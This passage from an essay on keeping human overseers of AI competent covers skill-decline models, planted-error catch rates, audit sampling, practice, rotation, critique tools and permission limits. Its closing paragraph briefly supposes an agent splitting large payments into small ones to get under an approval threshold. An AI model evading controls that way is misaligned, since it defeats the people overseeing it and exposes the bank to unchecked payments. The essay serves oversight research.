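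The model is more useful for understanding what happens to new generations. In some simulations, 2 percent of people are replaced at each step by newcomers whose capability equals the current average, so each cohort starts lower as the average falls. This is the kind of decline Russell fears. When Park and colleagues gave newcomers a fixed starting capability of 0.5 instead, the decline was slower but the outcome was similar. In this model, schools alone would not prevent the loss if people stopped practising afterwards. But the main results are averages, and a population with an average of 0.16 could still include a small group close to 1.

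### Measuring and protecting overseers' skills

Critch and Krueger suggest tracking human abilities as AI takes over more work. Without such records, a decline could go unnoticed, since an organisation's output may keep rising while its staff get worse at working without AI. At He and colleagues' company, the official count of accepted changes showed that output had risen but not that people were reviewing less of it.

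One way to measure oversight, recommended by Mitchell and colleagues, is to plant known errors in an AI system's work and count how many of them people catch. An organisation would need about 200 planted errors before a fall in the catch rate from 90 to 80 percent, and 200 after it, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the fall. One person who saw one planted error a week would need almost four years to reach 200, so managers could use this method to judge a department but not an individual. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such records amount to workplace surveillance. Staff could also learn to hunt for planted errors and neglect real ones.

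Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether people understand the AI research they are responsible for. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and require the people responsible to explain its design, behaviour and results at short notice and without help from AI. At least one of them would need to give an adequate answer about each important part. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could show that they understood it.

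A small sample can reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of all projects would fail, the chance that 17 random audits include at least one failure is

1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99

If only 5 percent would fail, the same assurance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated advice more carefully, so expecting an audit might also make people more attentive. But the audits have not yet been tried in practice, and a company racing its competitors would be tempted to lower the pass mark.

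Practice may prevent the loss of skill that testing can only detect. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, though how much practice they need probably varies by task. Unaided work is slower, so employers would need a reason to pay for it, such as a regulator's requirement.

Rotating staff can help with both fatigue and skill. Moving a reviewer from one AI agent to another may relieve boredom, but moving her to a team that does the work by hand also gives her practice. Shifts and compulsory breaks mainly help with fatigue. These are sensible precautions borrowed from other fields, and a trial that randomly assigned overseers to different rotations would show how much they help people oversee AI agents.

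AI tools that help people check AI are the only one of these remedies likely to keep pace with the volume of work. Researchers call the broader aim scalable oversight. In one approach, a model critiques another model's output and a person assesses the critique. Such tools are already common in software. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their reviews. But those who used it did not report less trouble with the volume of code, perhaps because developers with the most code to review were the most likely to adopt it.

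The tools can also weaken the skills they are meant to support. A reviewer who reads an AI summary before looking at the code may see only what the summary mentions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own judgement first, which would give them practice and reveal disagreements. But this would take longer, and they cite early evidence that users tend to dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

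Organisations can also rely less on overseers' alertness by restricting what an agent may do. A bank might let an agent prepare payments but require two people to approve any above a certain amount. Staff could then concentrate on a few hundred important decisions instead of skimming a hundred thousand trivial ones. Somebody still has to set the limit and notice if the agent starts splitting large payments into small ones.
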